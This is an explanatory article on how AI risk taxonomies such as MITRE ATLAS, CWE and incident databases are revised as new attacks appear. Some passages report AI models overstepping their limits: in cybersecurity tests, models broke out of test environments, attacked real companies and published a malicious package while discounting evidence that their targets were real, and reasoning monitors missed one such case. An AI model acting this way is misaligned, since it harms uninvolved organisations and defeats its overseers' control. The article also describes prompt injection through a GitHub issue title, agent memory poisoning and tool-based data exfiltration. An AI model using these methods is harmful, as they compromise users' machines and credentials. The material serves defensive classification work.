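# How AI Risk Taxonomies Should Be Revised as New Attacks Appear

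## What an AI risk taxonomy is and what a revision can break

An AI risk taxonomy is a published set of defined categories for sorting attacks on AI systems, weaknesses in those systems, incidents or harms. In April 2026 the American non-profit MITRE revised ATT&CK, the general list of hacking methods on which it modeled its AI list. It replaced the category Defense Evasion with two narrower ones and gave one of them, Stealth, the old category's code, TA0005. In *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the software company Elastic warns its customers that a security dashboard filtering on TA0005 can now mix older alerts filed under the broad meaning with newer ones filed under the narrow one.

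The dashboard's chart no longer measures one thing, even though nobody mistyped anything and no software failed. Maintainers can't avoid this risk by leaving their lists alone, because the attacks keep changing. Prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend, was only named in 2022, and earlier lists had no obvious place for it. Agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, often over many steps, have since given attackers more to target.

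### One case as attack, weakness, incident and harm

Cline is an AI coding assistant. Its developers had set up a bot powered by Anthropic's model Claude to sort bug reports on the project's GitHub page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against the bot, then tampered with stored files in the project's automated build system, to get credentials for publishing Cline's software. On February 17, 2026, someone used a publishing token to release an unauthorized version that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

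The attack is what the adversary did. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account in which the attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a bug report, and the bot read it and carried it out. MITRE's list of attacks on AI includes this as *Indirect* prompt injection, where the malicious text reaches the model through a separate channel such as a website or a database. An attack need not hurt anyone, as when the security researcher Adnan Khan tried this one on a copy of Cline's project and confirmed that it worked.

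The weakness is the type of flaw that the attack exploited, and it existed before the attack. MITRE lists it as CWE-1427. *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines it by how a product builds its prompts. The product puts outside data into them, and the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives.

The incident is the event of February 17, which has a list of parties and a number in a database, and the harm is what people suffered from it. LWN reported about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, each of which put an agent with full system access on a developer's computer without consent. Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked, so the attack did much less harm than it could have.

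Which incidents a list groups together depends on which of these it sorts by. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, includes among the year's new entries a petition to a Brazilian labor court that contained a hidden prompt, reportedly intended to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. A list sorted by attack would put this case beside Cline, but a list sorted by harm would separate them because their harms have almost nothing in common.

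These categories overlap. "Prompt injection" is the name of an attack in one MITRE list and an alternative name for a weakness in the other. MITRE says common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit, partly because research has concentrated on the attacks. The line between incident and harm is also unclear, because people disagree about whether an incident requires harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events that directly or indirectly cause harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. If Cline had pulled the rogue version before anyone downloaded it, the database could still have recorded an incident, but the OECD's 2024 definition would have excluded it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found this split across most of the field,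 with policy bodies tending to require that harm has occurred.

### The main lists

ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do, compiled from observed attacks. It has two main levels. A tactic is an intruder's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting in, and a technique is a method of reaching it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), plus smaller sets for phones and industrial control systems. MITRE now releases major versions each April and October. MITRE (2026) reports that users range from small organisations to the largest American companies. Vendors such as Elastic write ATT&CK codes into the rules that trigger alerts.

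MITRE modelled ATLAS, the AI counterpart, on ATT&CK. It is for security analysts and AI developers who want to know what realistic threats look like, or to test their own systems by attacking them. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, all of which link to an ATT&CK tactic except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project whose contributors include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, which leaves users little time to adjust to one version before the next.

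CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of software and hardware flaws that MITRE maintains with a community of contributors. Developers use it to learn what to avoid, and people who catalogue vulnerabilities use it to label root causes. Version 4.20, from April 2026, has 944 weaknesses at several levels of abstraction, from "pillars" at the top down to "variants" that concern a particular language or technology. MITRE groups 17 of them as relevant to AI products, and only four of those are specific to AI. The other 13 are long-known weaknesses such as path traversal and command injection, since many reported AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws in a product that contains a model.

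The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter and serves a different purpose. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish ranked lists of security risks. This list, first issued in 2023, covers applications built on large language models. It freely mixes attacks (prompt injection), weaknesses (improper output handling) and outcomes (misinformation), which would be a fault in a statistical classification but matters less to a development team that wants ten things to check before launch.

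The AI Incident Database is a collection of cases, not a taxonomy. Editors at a non-profit sort news reports and public submissions into numbered incidents that researchers, journalists and policymakers can search. The database hosts several taxonomies, some based on technical cause and others on harm, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these taxonomies covers the whole database. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton cautions against treating the number of incidents in any group as a measure of how often that harm occurs. For example, the database includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo largely because Atherton searched for them.

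### Identifier, name and scope

An entry is one category in a taxonomy, and it has three parts that a reviser should keep separate. The identifier is the fixed code that software and reports use to refer to the entry. The name is what people call it. The scope is the set of cases that its definition covers. ATLAS stores a code, a name and a description in separate fields, so a maintainer can change any of them without changing the others.

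OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so their identifiers routinely change between editions. Sensitive Information Disclosure was LLM06 in the first edition but is LLM02 in the 2025 edition, where LLM06 is Excessive Agency. A citation of "LLM06" is therefore ambiguous without a year. Changing only a name does the least damage. When MITRE renamed the ATLAS tactic ML Attack Staging to AI Attack Staging, it kept the code AML.TA0001, so all existing links still worked.

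Changes of scope are the hardest to spot because the code and name can both stay the same. One example is the word "incident" in the AI Incident Database, though it defines the scope of the whole collection rather than a single entry. The original definition required an AI system to have caused harm, or very nearly caused it. The current one requires an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". Sidhu and colleagues treat this as a clarification of who or what can be harmed, but as written it also requires less evidence, so a report that failed the old test could pass the new one.

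An entry's scope can change without anyone editing the entry. The July 2026 ATLAS file still had a tactic called Defense Evasion that linked to TA0005, which MITRE had narrowed in April and now calls Stealth. The link happens to still fit fairly well, because both tactics are about avoiding detection.

### Five operations

Almost any revision comes down to five operations, alone or combined. They differ most in what they do to records that already exist.

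| Operation | What the maintainer does | Example | Effect on old records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add | Creates an entry for cases that no existing entry takes in | CWE-1434, on unsafe settings for running a generative model | Earlier cases of the kind stay wherever people put them |
| Absorb | Places a new kind of case under an existing entry, with or without widening its definition | "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | None move, but later counts for the entry include the new kind |
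| Split | Replaces one entry by two or more narrower ones | ATT&CK's Defense Evasion | Someone has to decide where each record goes |
| Merge | Replaces two or more entries by one | ATT&CK's T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006, now T1685 | A program can convert them, at the cost of detail |
| Rename | Changes an entry's name, with or without a change of scope | ATLAS's ML Attack Staging | None, if the scope stays the same |

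Splitting a category makes more work for users than merging several. For the merged codes, Elastic can tell customers to point every rule that uses one of them at T1685, without reviewing each rule. For rules under the old Defense Evasion, which was split, customers have to judge case by case whether the behaviour was hiding from a defence or disabling it, and the old record may not contain the answer.

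A revision can also withdraw entries. ATT&CK revokes an entry when it has a named replacement and deprecates it when it has none. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) show, for example, that the April revision replaced Default Credentials with Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials. Either kind of entry can return. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique for attacks on phones that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022. Restoring an entry is safe only if nobody has reused its code for something else.

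### What classification research offers a reviser

Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann, who work on information systems, asked when the builder of a taxonomy may stop. In their 2013 paper, *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*, the builder works in rounds, sorting objects and adjusting the categories, until a set of ending conditions holds. Some conditions are objective. The builder must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, no category may be empty, and the last round must not have added, merged or split anything. Five more call for judgement:

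- Concise: there are few enough dimensions for a person to keep in mind.
- Robust: the categories separate the objects in ways that matter to the user.
- Comprehensive: every known object has a place.
- Extendible: new categories can go in without a rebuild.
- Explanatory: knowing an object's category tells the user something useful about it.

People still use these tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, checks a scheme for describing people who might misuse AI models against both sets. Some of the conditions conflict, most obviously conciseness and comprehensiveness. The requirement that the last round changed nothing can hold only for the objects examined so far. A list of AI attacks that passes in June may fail in July, when a new kind of attack appears, so a taxonomy is only ever finished for now, and extendibility probably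 matters more here than in a field that doesn't change.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications in use, from the international list of diseases to apartheid South Africa's racial categories, which determined where a person could live. They argue that people build categories into forms, software, payment rules and laws until hardly anyone notices them. The maintainers then have to deal less with the list itself than with everything other people have attached to it. Bowker and Star also doubt that any working classification has ever met the textbook ideal of consistent principles, exclusive categories and complete coverage. TA0005 fits their account closely. Elastic's software copies this label into every alert that a matching rule produces, and changing the rule later does not change the copies.

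Biologists have long had to keep names stable while categories change. The International Code of Zoological Nomenclature ties each species name to a type, usually one preserved specimen. When biologists split a species, the group that contains the type keeps the old name. When they merge two, they normally keep the older name, under the rule of priority. The Code doesn't set where one species ends and the next begins, so researchers can disagree about that without making the names confusing. For a long time, most biologists counted all African elephants as *Loxodonta africana*. Those who now treat the forest elephant as a separate species call it *Loxodonta cyclotis* and keep the old name for the savanna elephant.

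Security taxonomies have no type specimens. Giving each entry one reference case would help settle which entry keeps the code after a split, but it would not have prevented the dashboard problem, because old records would still be ambiguous. An old TA0005 alert may concern hiding or sabotage, just as an old record of *Loxodonta africana* may refer to either African elephant species. Biologists deal with this by writing *sensu lato*, "in the broad sense", after a name they mean in its wider scope. The nearest equivalent in security is to store the version number next to the code.

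### Following the technology or standing still

No naming rule removes the conflict between describing current attacks well and keeping counts comparable from year to year. If maintainers change the categories to follow the technology, this year's counts can't be compared with last year's. Freezing the categories keeps the counts comparable in form, but new kinds of cases then accumulate in the residual category, the "other" entry for whatever fits nowhere else. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That taxonomy would now sort most incidents into "other", so its trend lines would be unbroken but would show almost nothing about the systems people use.

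Statisticians can measure the break, for example with a comparability ratio, which is the number of cases a category receives under the new version divided by the number it receives under the old. But measuring takes time and money, and a revision often helps some users and hurts others. A defender writing detection rules this week wants the newest categories and can do without last year's totals, but a regulator who wants to know whether a reporting law reduced prompt injection needs the category to be the same before and after the law took effect.

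## Choosing what to sort by: cause, method or harm

Maintainers first have to choose what their categories will describe. An AI incident has a technical cause, involves some method or technology, and does some harm, and a list can sort by any of these. The choice largely determines how often they will have to revise the list, because AI methods change every few years, while injury and financial loss are much the same whatever technology causes them.

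The AI Incident Database is a good place to compare the options because outside groups have tried all of them on its cases. Its own records contain almost no categories. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, list the fields as a number, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. They consider the lack of fields for cause and severity a defect, but it also makes revision easier. Contributors add their classifications as separate layers, which they can change or abandon without altering the incident records.

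### What a coder has to decide

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) sorts incidents by technical cause, which the coder infers in steps. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), the coder starts with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which news reports nearly always reveal. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, checks which technologies those systems used, and infers the likely technology in the new case with help from experts. A second search, by both goal and technology, suggests a failure cause such as "distributional bias". Coders mark every label "known" or "potential" and link it to the passage that supports it. There is no fixed list of tags, so coders can add new ones as needed.

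PhD-level experts coded the first 41 incidents, and 51% of their labels were "potential", meaning informed guesses. The lookup can also make new attacks harder to spot, because it tends to match unfamiliar failures to causes already on file.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts by harm instead. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts a case as AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. A "harm event" definitely happened, while a "harm issue" reasonably could have. The crash of a driverless train into a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't count, because staff had neglected to apply the train's brakes after maintenance and the AI played no part.

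The coder then decides whether the harm was tangible, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible, such as discrimination. CSET's version for the AI Incident Database adds near misses, in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented a tangible harm. CSET's coders disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some people would call a harm and others a nuisance.

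The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* to organize risks that other people had already listed. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. For the causal taxonomy, a coder decides whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment, with an "Other" option for each question. The answers don't identify what was technically wrong with a system. For the domain taxonomy, the coder picks the best fit among 24 subdomains in seven domains.

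The MIT domains are only roughly a harm taxonomy, although Sidhu and colleagues class them as one. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" describes what somebody did, and "Lack of capability or robustness" is closer to a cause. Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the domains have no specific category for physical harm, financial loss or property damage.

### One crash under four taxonomies

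In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the crash to an AI model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, and so recognized the victim late. The car also had a safety driver, whom American investigators later found to have been looking at a phone. These are the labels that the definitions suggest:

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Likely labels |
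| --- | --- | --- |
| GMF | What the system was for, how it worked, what failed | Autonomous driving (known); neural network for image recognition (potential); failure to recognize jaywalkers (known) |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Who suffered what, and whether an AI system's behavior led to it | Tangible harm event; physical health or safety |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who caused it, whether on purpose, and when | AI or Other; unintentional; timing disputable |
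| MIT domain taxonomy | Which subdomain fits best | 7.3, Lack of capability or robustness |

The causal taxonomy looks the simplest of the four but causes the most trouble. In the 2026 edition, "Other" includes risks that arise from human-AI interaction, which could cover this death because a more attentive driver might have prevented it. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has an older copy of the definitions, which limits "Other" to cases where the main cause is ambiguous or is neither human nor AI. A coder could therefore choose "Other" using the 2026 edition and "AI" using the older copy.

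Timing is no easier to classify. In the database's copy, a product counts as deployed once end users, and not just developers, have it. By that rule the crash was pre-deployment, even though it killed someone on a public road. CSET avoids the problem by asking separately whether the developer was testing the system in real operating conditions.

The domain label leaves out the death. A regulator counting fatalities would need CSET's label, while an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would want GMF's.

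### How the CSET and MIT schemes changed

CSET produced its first version in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page still has the results. That version sorted by harm and cause together. It had a severity scale, a category for psychological harm (18 incidents), and a field for three kinds of AI failure:

- Specification: the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator really intended (45 incidents).
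- Robustness: the system became unsafe because of its environment or its inputs (35).
- Assurance: nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran (16).

Coders marked the cause unknown or unclear in another 22 cases.

Version 1 introduced the four-part test and the division into tangible and intangible harm. As Hoffmann and Frase describe it, Version 1 has no counterpart to the field for AI failures, and they leave severity to future work. It also dropped the category for psychological harm. They kept three intangible harms that came up often, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to judge: harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

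The database keeps the old labels unchanged under their own heading, which is much better than mixing them with the new ones. But Hoffmann and Frase provide no crosswalk, a table showing where each old category went, so a reader can't tell from their report what happened to the 18 psychological cases. The page for version 0 is also confusing because it opens with a description of the second edition.

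CSET applied version 1 to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give many of the counts both for all coded incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In the information and communication sector, for example, the counts are 82 and 59. Other maintainers could copy this easy way of showing readers how much a definition affects the counts.

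Slattery and colleagues did most of their revision of the MIT domains before publishing them. They started from a six-area taxonomy of language-model risks, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and others. They sorted their collected risks into it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until all the relevant risks had a place. The most common risks that did not fit concerned AI safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and the failure of competition and governance to keep development safe. The resulting taxonomy had a seventh domain, for AI system safety, failures and limitations.

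The list appears to have gained only one subdomain since its release in August 2024. Subdomain 7.6, Multi-agent risks, covers dangers such as collusion or cascading failures among interacting AI systems. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes this addition as part of the update that brought the total to 65 source documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives that total for version 3, from April 2025.

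The AI Incident Database's copy of the taxonomy, which covers 988 incidents, still has 23 subdomains and lacks the one added for multi-agent risks. If two trading agents colluded, someone classifying the incident with this copy would have to file it under another subdomain, perhaps misalignment or lack of robustness. A researcher who finds no multi-agent incidents there therefore can't tell whether any occurred.

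### Whether harm categories last longer

Many people expect harm categories to outlast method categories, and the MIT domains mostly support this. The number of risks in the repository more than doubled between August 2024 and December 2025, while the number of subdomains rose by one. A list of methods would have been much harder to keep current. Sidhu and colleagues give a hypothetical but convincing example of a list written before transformers, whose "other" entry becomes overfull. GMF's open tags avoid that problem because a coder can add "Transformer Neural Network", but older incidents won't have the new tag unless someone goes back and adds it.

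But durable categories tend to be vague. The prompt injection attack on Cline fits MIT subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", as written, and nearly any future attack on an AI system would too. An engineer who reads that label learns only that there was an attack. The weakness entry CWE-1427 is far more useful for a repair because it points to how the product builds its prompts.

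Harm lists also change more than people tend to assume. In 2025, Mylius built a severity scale with ten harm categories based on CSET's. The current version, in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, has 13. The three additions are epistemic harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and psychological harm, which CSET had once included and then dropped. None of these harms is new, but chatbots and image generators have probably made them common enough in AI incidents that people now want to count them. If so, harm lists also change with the technology, though more slowly.

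A harm category can also keep its name and definition while its contents change. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 283 incidents (68%) in the misuse domain of the database's MIT copy, and 329 of 426 (77%) in the tracker's larger set. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, this category's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The fraud category is still defined the same way, but readers now learn less about a case from knowing that it belongs there.

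A different problem with cause categories is that a list of failures can go out of date just because more people start misusing systems that work. In a deepfake scam, the image generator may work exactly as designed, so a coder looking for a technical failure may find nothing to record. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls rejecting "accidents, failures, malfunctions" as names for what the database collects, because those words leave out intentional harm. The tracker now labels 51% of incidents as intentionally caused.

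On balance the claim holds, but the evidence is limited. It comes mainly from one published list over 16 months, and nobody seems to have tracked a list sorted by method over the same period for comparison.

### Using several schemes at once

A maintainer can sort by more than one basis. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction, but that a database can use several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) makes the same point about CSET's taxonomy and GMF, which serve distinct goals. A maintainer could sensibly pair a harm list that rarely changes with a method list that changes often, so that harm trends stay comparable when the methods are revised.

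Each extra scheme adds labor because people have to go through the same reports again. Two CSET coders classified each incident independently, other people reviewed their work, and the project got through about 12 incidents a month. The database has lately added about 50 a month. The labor required is probably the main reason none of the hosted taxonomies covers the full database.

Language models have greatly reduced the work of classifying incidents. Mylius's tool makes two calls to Anthropic's Claude for each incident, one to summarize and classify it and the other to rate the severity of the harm. The second call gets only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker uses a later version of this approach and covers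 every incident, so the gap remains only in the labels that the database itself hosts.

Fast coding matters even more for revision than for coverage. One reason Mylius gives for automating is that new or updated taxonomies can then be applied to old data, and a maintainer who can recode everything in a few days has less reason to fear changing the list. The definitions still have to be kept clear and updated copies supplied, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* leaves that responsibility with the contributors. Under the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), editors prefer contributors who will maintain a taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents, and they want unique identifiers for its categories.

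### When the category is a law

A category that triggers a legal duty needs a single definition, because a company has to know whether it must file a report. Sidhu and colleagues describe the two main examples. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires reports of a "critical safety incident".

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
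| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or injury | 15 days |
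| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days |

SB 53's deadline shrinks to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

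The European definition sorts almost entirely by harm. The first three triggers in California's definition do too, but the fourth describes what a model does, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The fourth trigger lets the state learn about a dangerous model early. It is also based on a particular view of how AI systems misbehave, so it will probably need revising first.

Neither definition would produce a useful count of attacks. The Cline attack caused no known injury or data leak, so it probably wouldn't trigger either law. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't meet SB 53's first trigger unless someone is injured or killed.

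SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems would have started on August 2, 2026. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that amendments from the EU's Digital Omnibus package came into force in July 2026, when some of the Act's obligations did not yet apply. Companies should check the dates in the amended text.

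Legal categories are the hardest to revise because changing their wording changes who has to report. CSET could drop psychological harm by publishing a new edition, but a legislature has to negotiate its changes. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024 because they were building a machine-readable vocabulary for it while the EU was still writing it. The European Commission can update the Act's list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but it can't use them to change the definition of a serious incident.

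A legal category is easiest to change before anyone has reported under it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, so reports from the two states should be comparable. If California later amends its wording, New York will have to make the same change to keep them comparable.

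## Deciding whether a failure is new and adding an entry for it

A legislature may need years to add a category, but MITRE can add one to ATLAS within a month. Because it is so easy, maintainers need a test for when to do it. Five questions cover most of what matters, and the order saves work:

1. Does an existing definition already take the case in?
2. Would people have to detect it or fix it differently from the cases already there?
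3. Is it one event or a recurring pattern?
4. What evidence is there for it?
5. Who would use the entry?

If an existing definition fits a failure, and detection and repair stay the same, the maintainer can file the case under the old entry, however much press attention it got. A group of incidents from 2026 is harder to classify because people disagreed about whether anything in them was new, and the company at the center changed its account within two months.

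### The test-environment incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. It describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

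The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

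### Whether an existing definition fits

Whether a failure is new depends on the list used for comparison. Besides ATLAS, CWE and the AI Incident Database, a natural one to check is the list of agent failures maintained by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides these failures into security failures, in which the agent system itself loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which often harm users or society at large.

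| List | Where the incidents would go | What that leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | Nowhere as a whole, though Escape to Host resembles one step of OpenAI's case | Anything that happens without an adversary |
| CWE | Under the victims' own flaws, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) | The open connection, and why the models kept going |
| Microsoft's agent list | Among the safety failures, with no close match in the 2026 additions | The specific way in which the models went wrong |
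| AI Incident Database | Under one or more incident numbers | The type of failure, until a contributor classifies it |

Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as covering what adversaries do to AI-enabled systems. In these incidents, the AI was the attacker, and nobody had told it to target those companies. A maintainer could treat the model as the adversary. Its steps would then fit ATT&CK fairly well, since ATT&CK covers break-ins to ordinary systems, and MITRE added AI-enabled techniques to it in October 2026. But anyone reading such a record would assume that an intruder had chosen the target.

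Microsoft's list has a similar gap. The closest-sounding entry is Goal Hijacking, one of seven that Microsoft added in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Goal Hijacking requires an attacker who redirects the agent, but these models pursued the goal their testers had set.

The cases would easily qualify for the AI Incident Database, whose definition of an incident requires only that an AI system be implicated in alleged harm or near harm. Its editors would still have to decide how many incidents to record, because four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and Anthropic counts them as one incident.

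### Whether it needs different detection or a different fix

There is a good argument that these incidents don't need a new category. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and sees the same problem in Anthropic's. The fix would then be the familiar one of isolating test machines properly and checking that the isolation works. Anthropic took nearly the same view in July, when it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend.

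By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence about whether the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it less plausible that it was in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic now identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when that could do harm.

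These faults call for different detection methods. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model reasoned that everything was simulated and this led the monitors to the same conclusion. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Isolation is not a complete fix either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. An entry for misconfigured test environments created on July 30 would have excluded this closely related case five days later. A definition should describe the model's conduct,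 because that is what recurs across the incidents.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI auditor Eticas, split a risk in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* if assessing it would take two different methods. They merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. Checking a network connection is very different from checking a model's judgment, so under this rule the risks they test for belong in separate entries.

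### Whether it recurs, how good the evidence is, and who would use the entry

The same partner built all four tests, so the four incidents are weaker evidence of a pattern than four unrelated cases would be. The OpenAI and UK cases add more evidence because the models there reached the internet by other routes. Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The failure probably recurs when a model has a hacking task and no safeguards, and is very rare otherwise.

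Anthropic has complete logs and is publishing the Mythos 5 transcript, so the evidence of what the models did is unusually good. There is weaker evidence of why they did it, because Anthropic found no single root cause and is investigating its own product. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

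Anthropic says the incidents are not "categorically new failure modes", because it had already seen milder forms. In one business simulation, for example, a model rationalized price-fixing that it had earlier called unethical. A maintainer may still need to add an entry, because a company can know about a failure from its own testing when no public list includes it.

The likely users of an entry are people who run or audit tests of agents. A security analyst at one of the victims would have little need for it, because from the victim's side the attack was an ordinary break-in.

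On this evidence, the incidents belong in an incident database right away, and CWE and ATLAS need no new entries. A list of agent failures could reasonably add one provisional entry for agents that harm real systems while discounting evidence that the systems are real.

### How ATLAS took in agents

Attacks on agents raised the same question for ATLAS on a much larger scale, and MITRE mostly answered by adding entries. In autumn 2025 it added 14 techniques and sub-techniques that it had developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Three of them give a good idea of the rest:

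- **AI Agent Context Poisoning:** an adversary manipulates the text that an agent's language model works from, so that its behavior changes persistently. There is a sub-technique for poisoning the agent's memory, which carries over into future sessions, and another for poisoning a single conversation thread.
- **Modify AI Agent Configuration:** an adversary changes the files that set up an agent. The change outlasts any one agent and affects every agent that shares the files.
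- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation:** an adversary prompts an agent to use a tool that can write or send something, such as email, and hides stolen data in what the tool sends.

These failures differ enough from older entries to justify adding them. A defender who watches for stolen data leaving by unusual routes may see nothing odd about an agent sending an email with its own tool. A poisoned memory keeps affecting the agent after the defender deletes the message that poisoned it.

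Early in 2026, MITRE added more techniques that Zenity had contributed to, including planting bad data where an agent's tools will pick it up and luring AI browsers into harmful clicks. One of the techniques, AI Service API, had already been used in a real attack when MITRE added it. Attackers had used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, as a hidden channel for sending commands to a backdoor.

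OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed on users' machines, came out in January 2026 and spread very quickly. On February 9 MITRE published an investigation of it, which Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, presents as a search for the techniques that adversaries depend on. MITRE (2026) goes through four cases, the latest from February 3:

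- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and could reach stored credentials through them.
- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, to show that it could run code on a user's system.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the whole computer.
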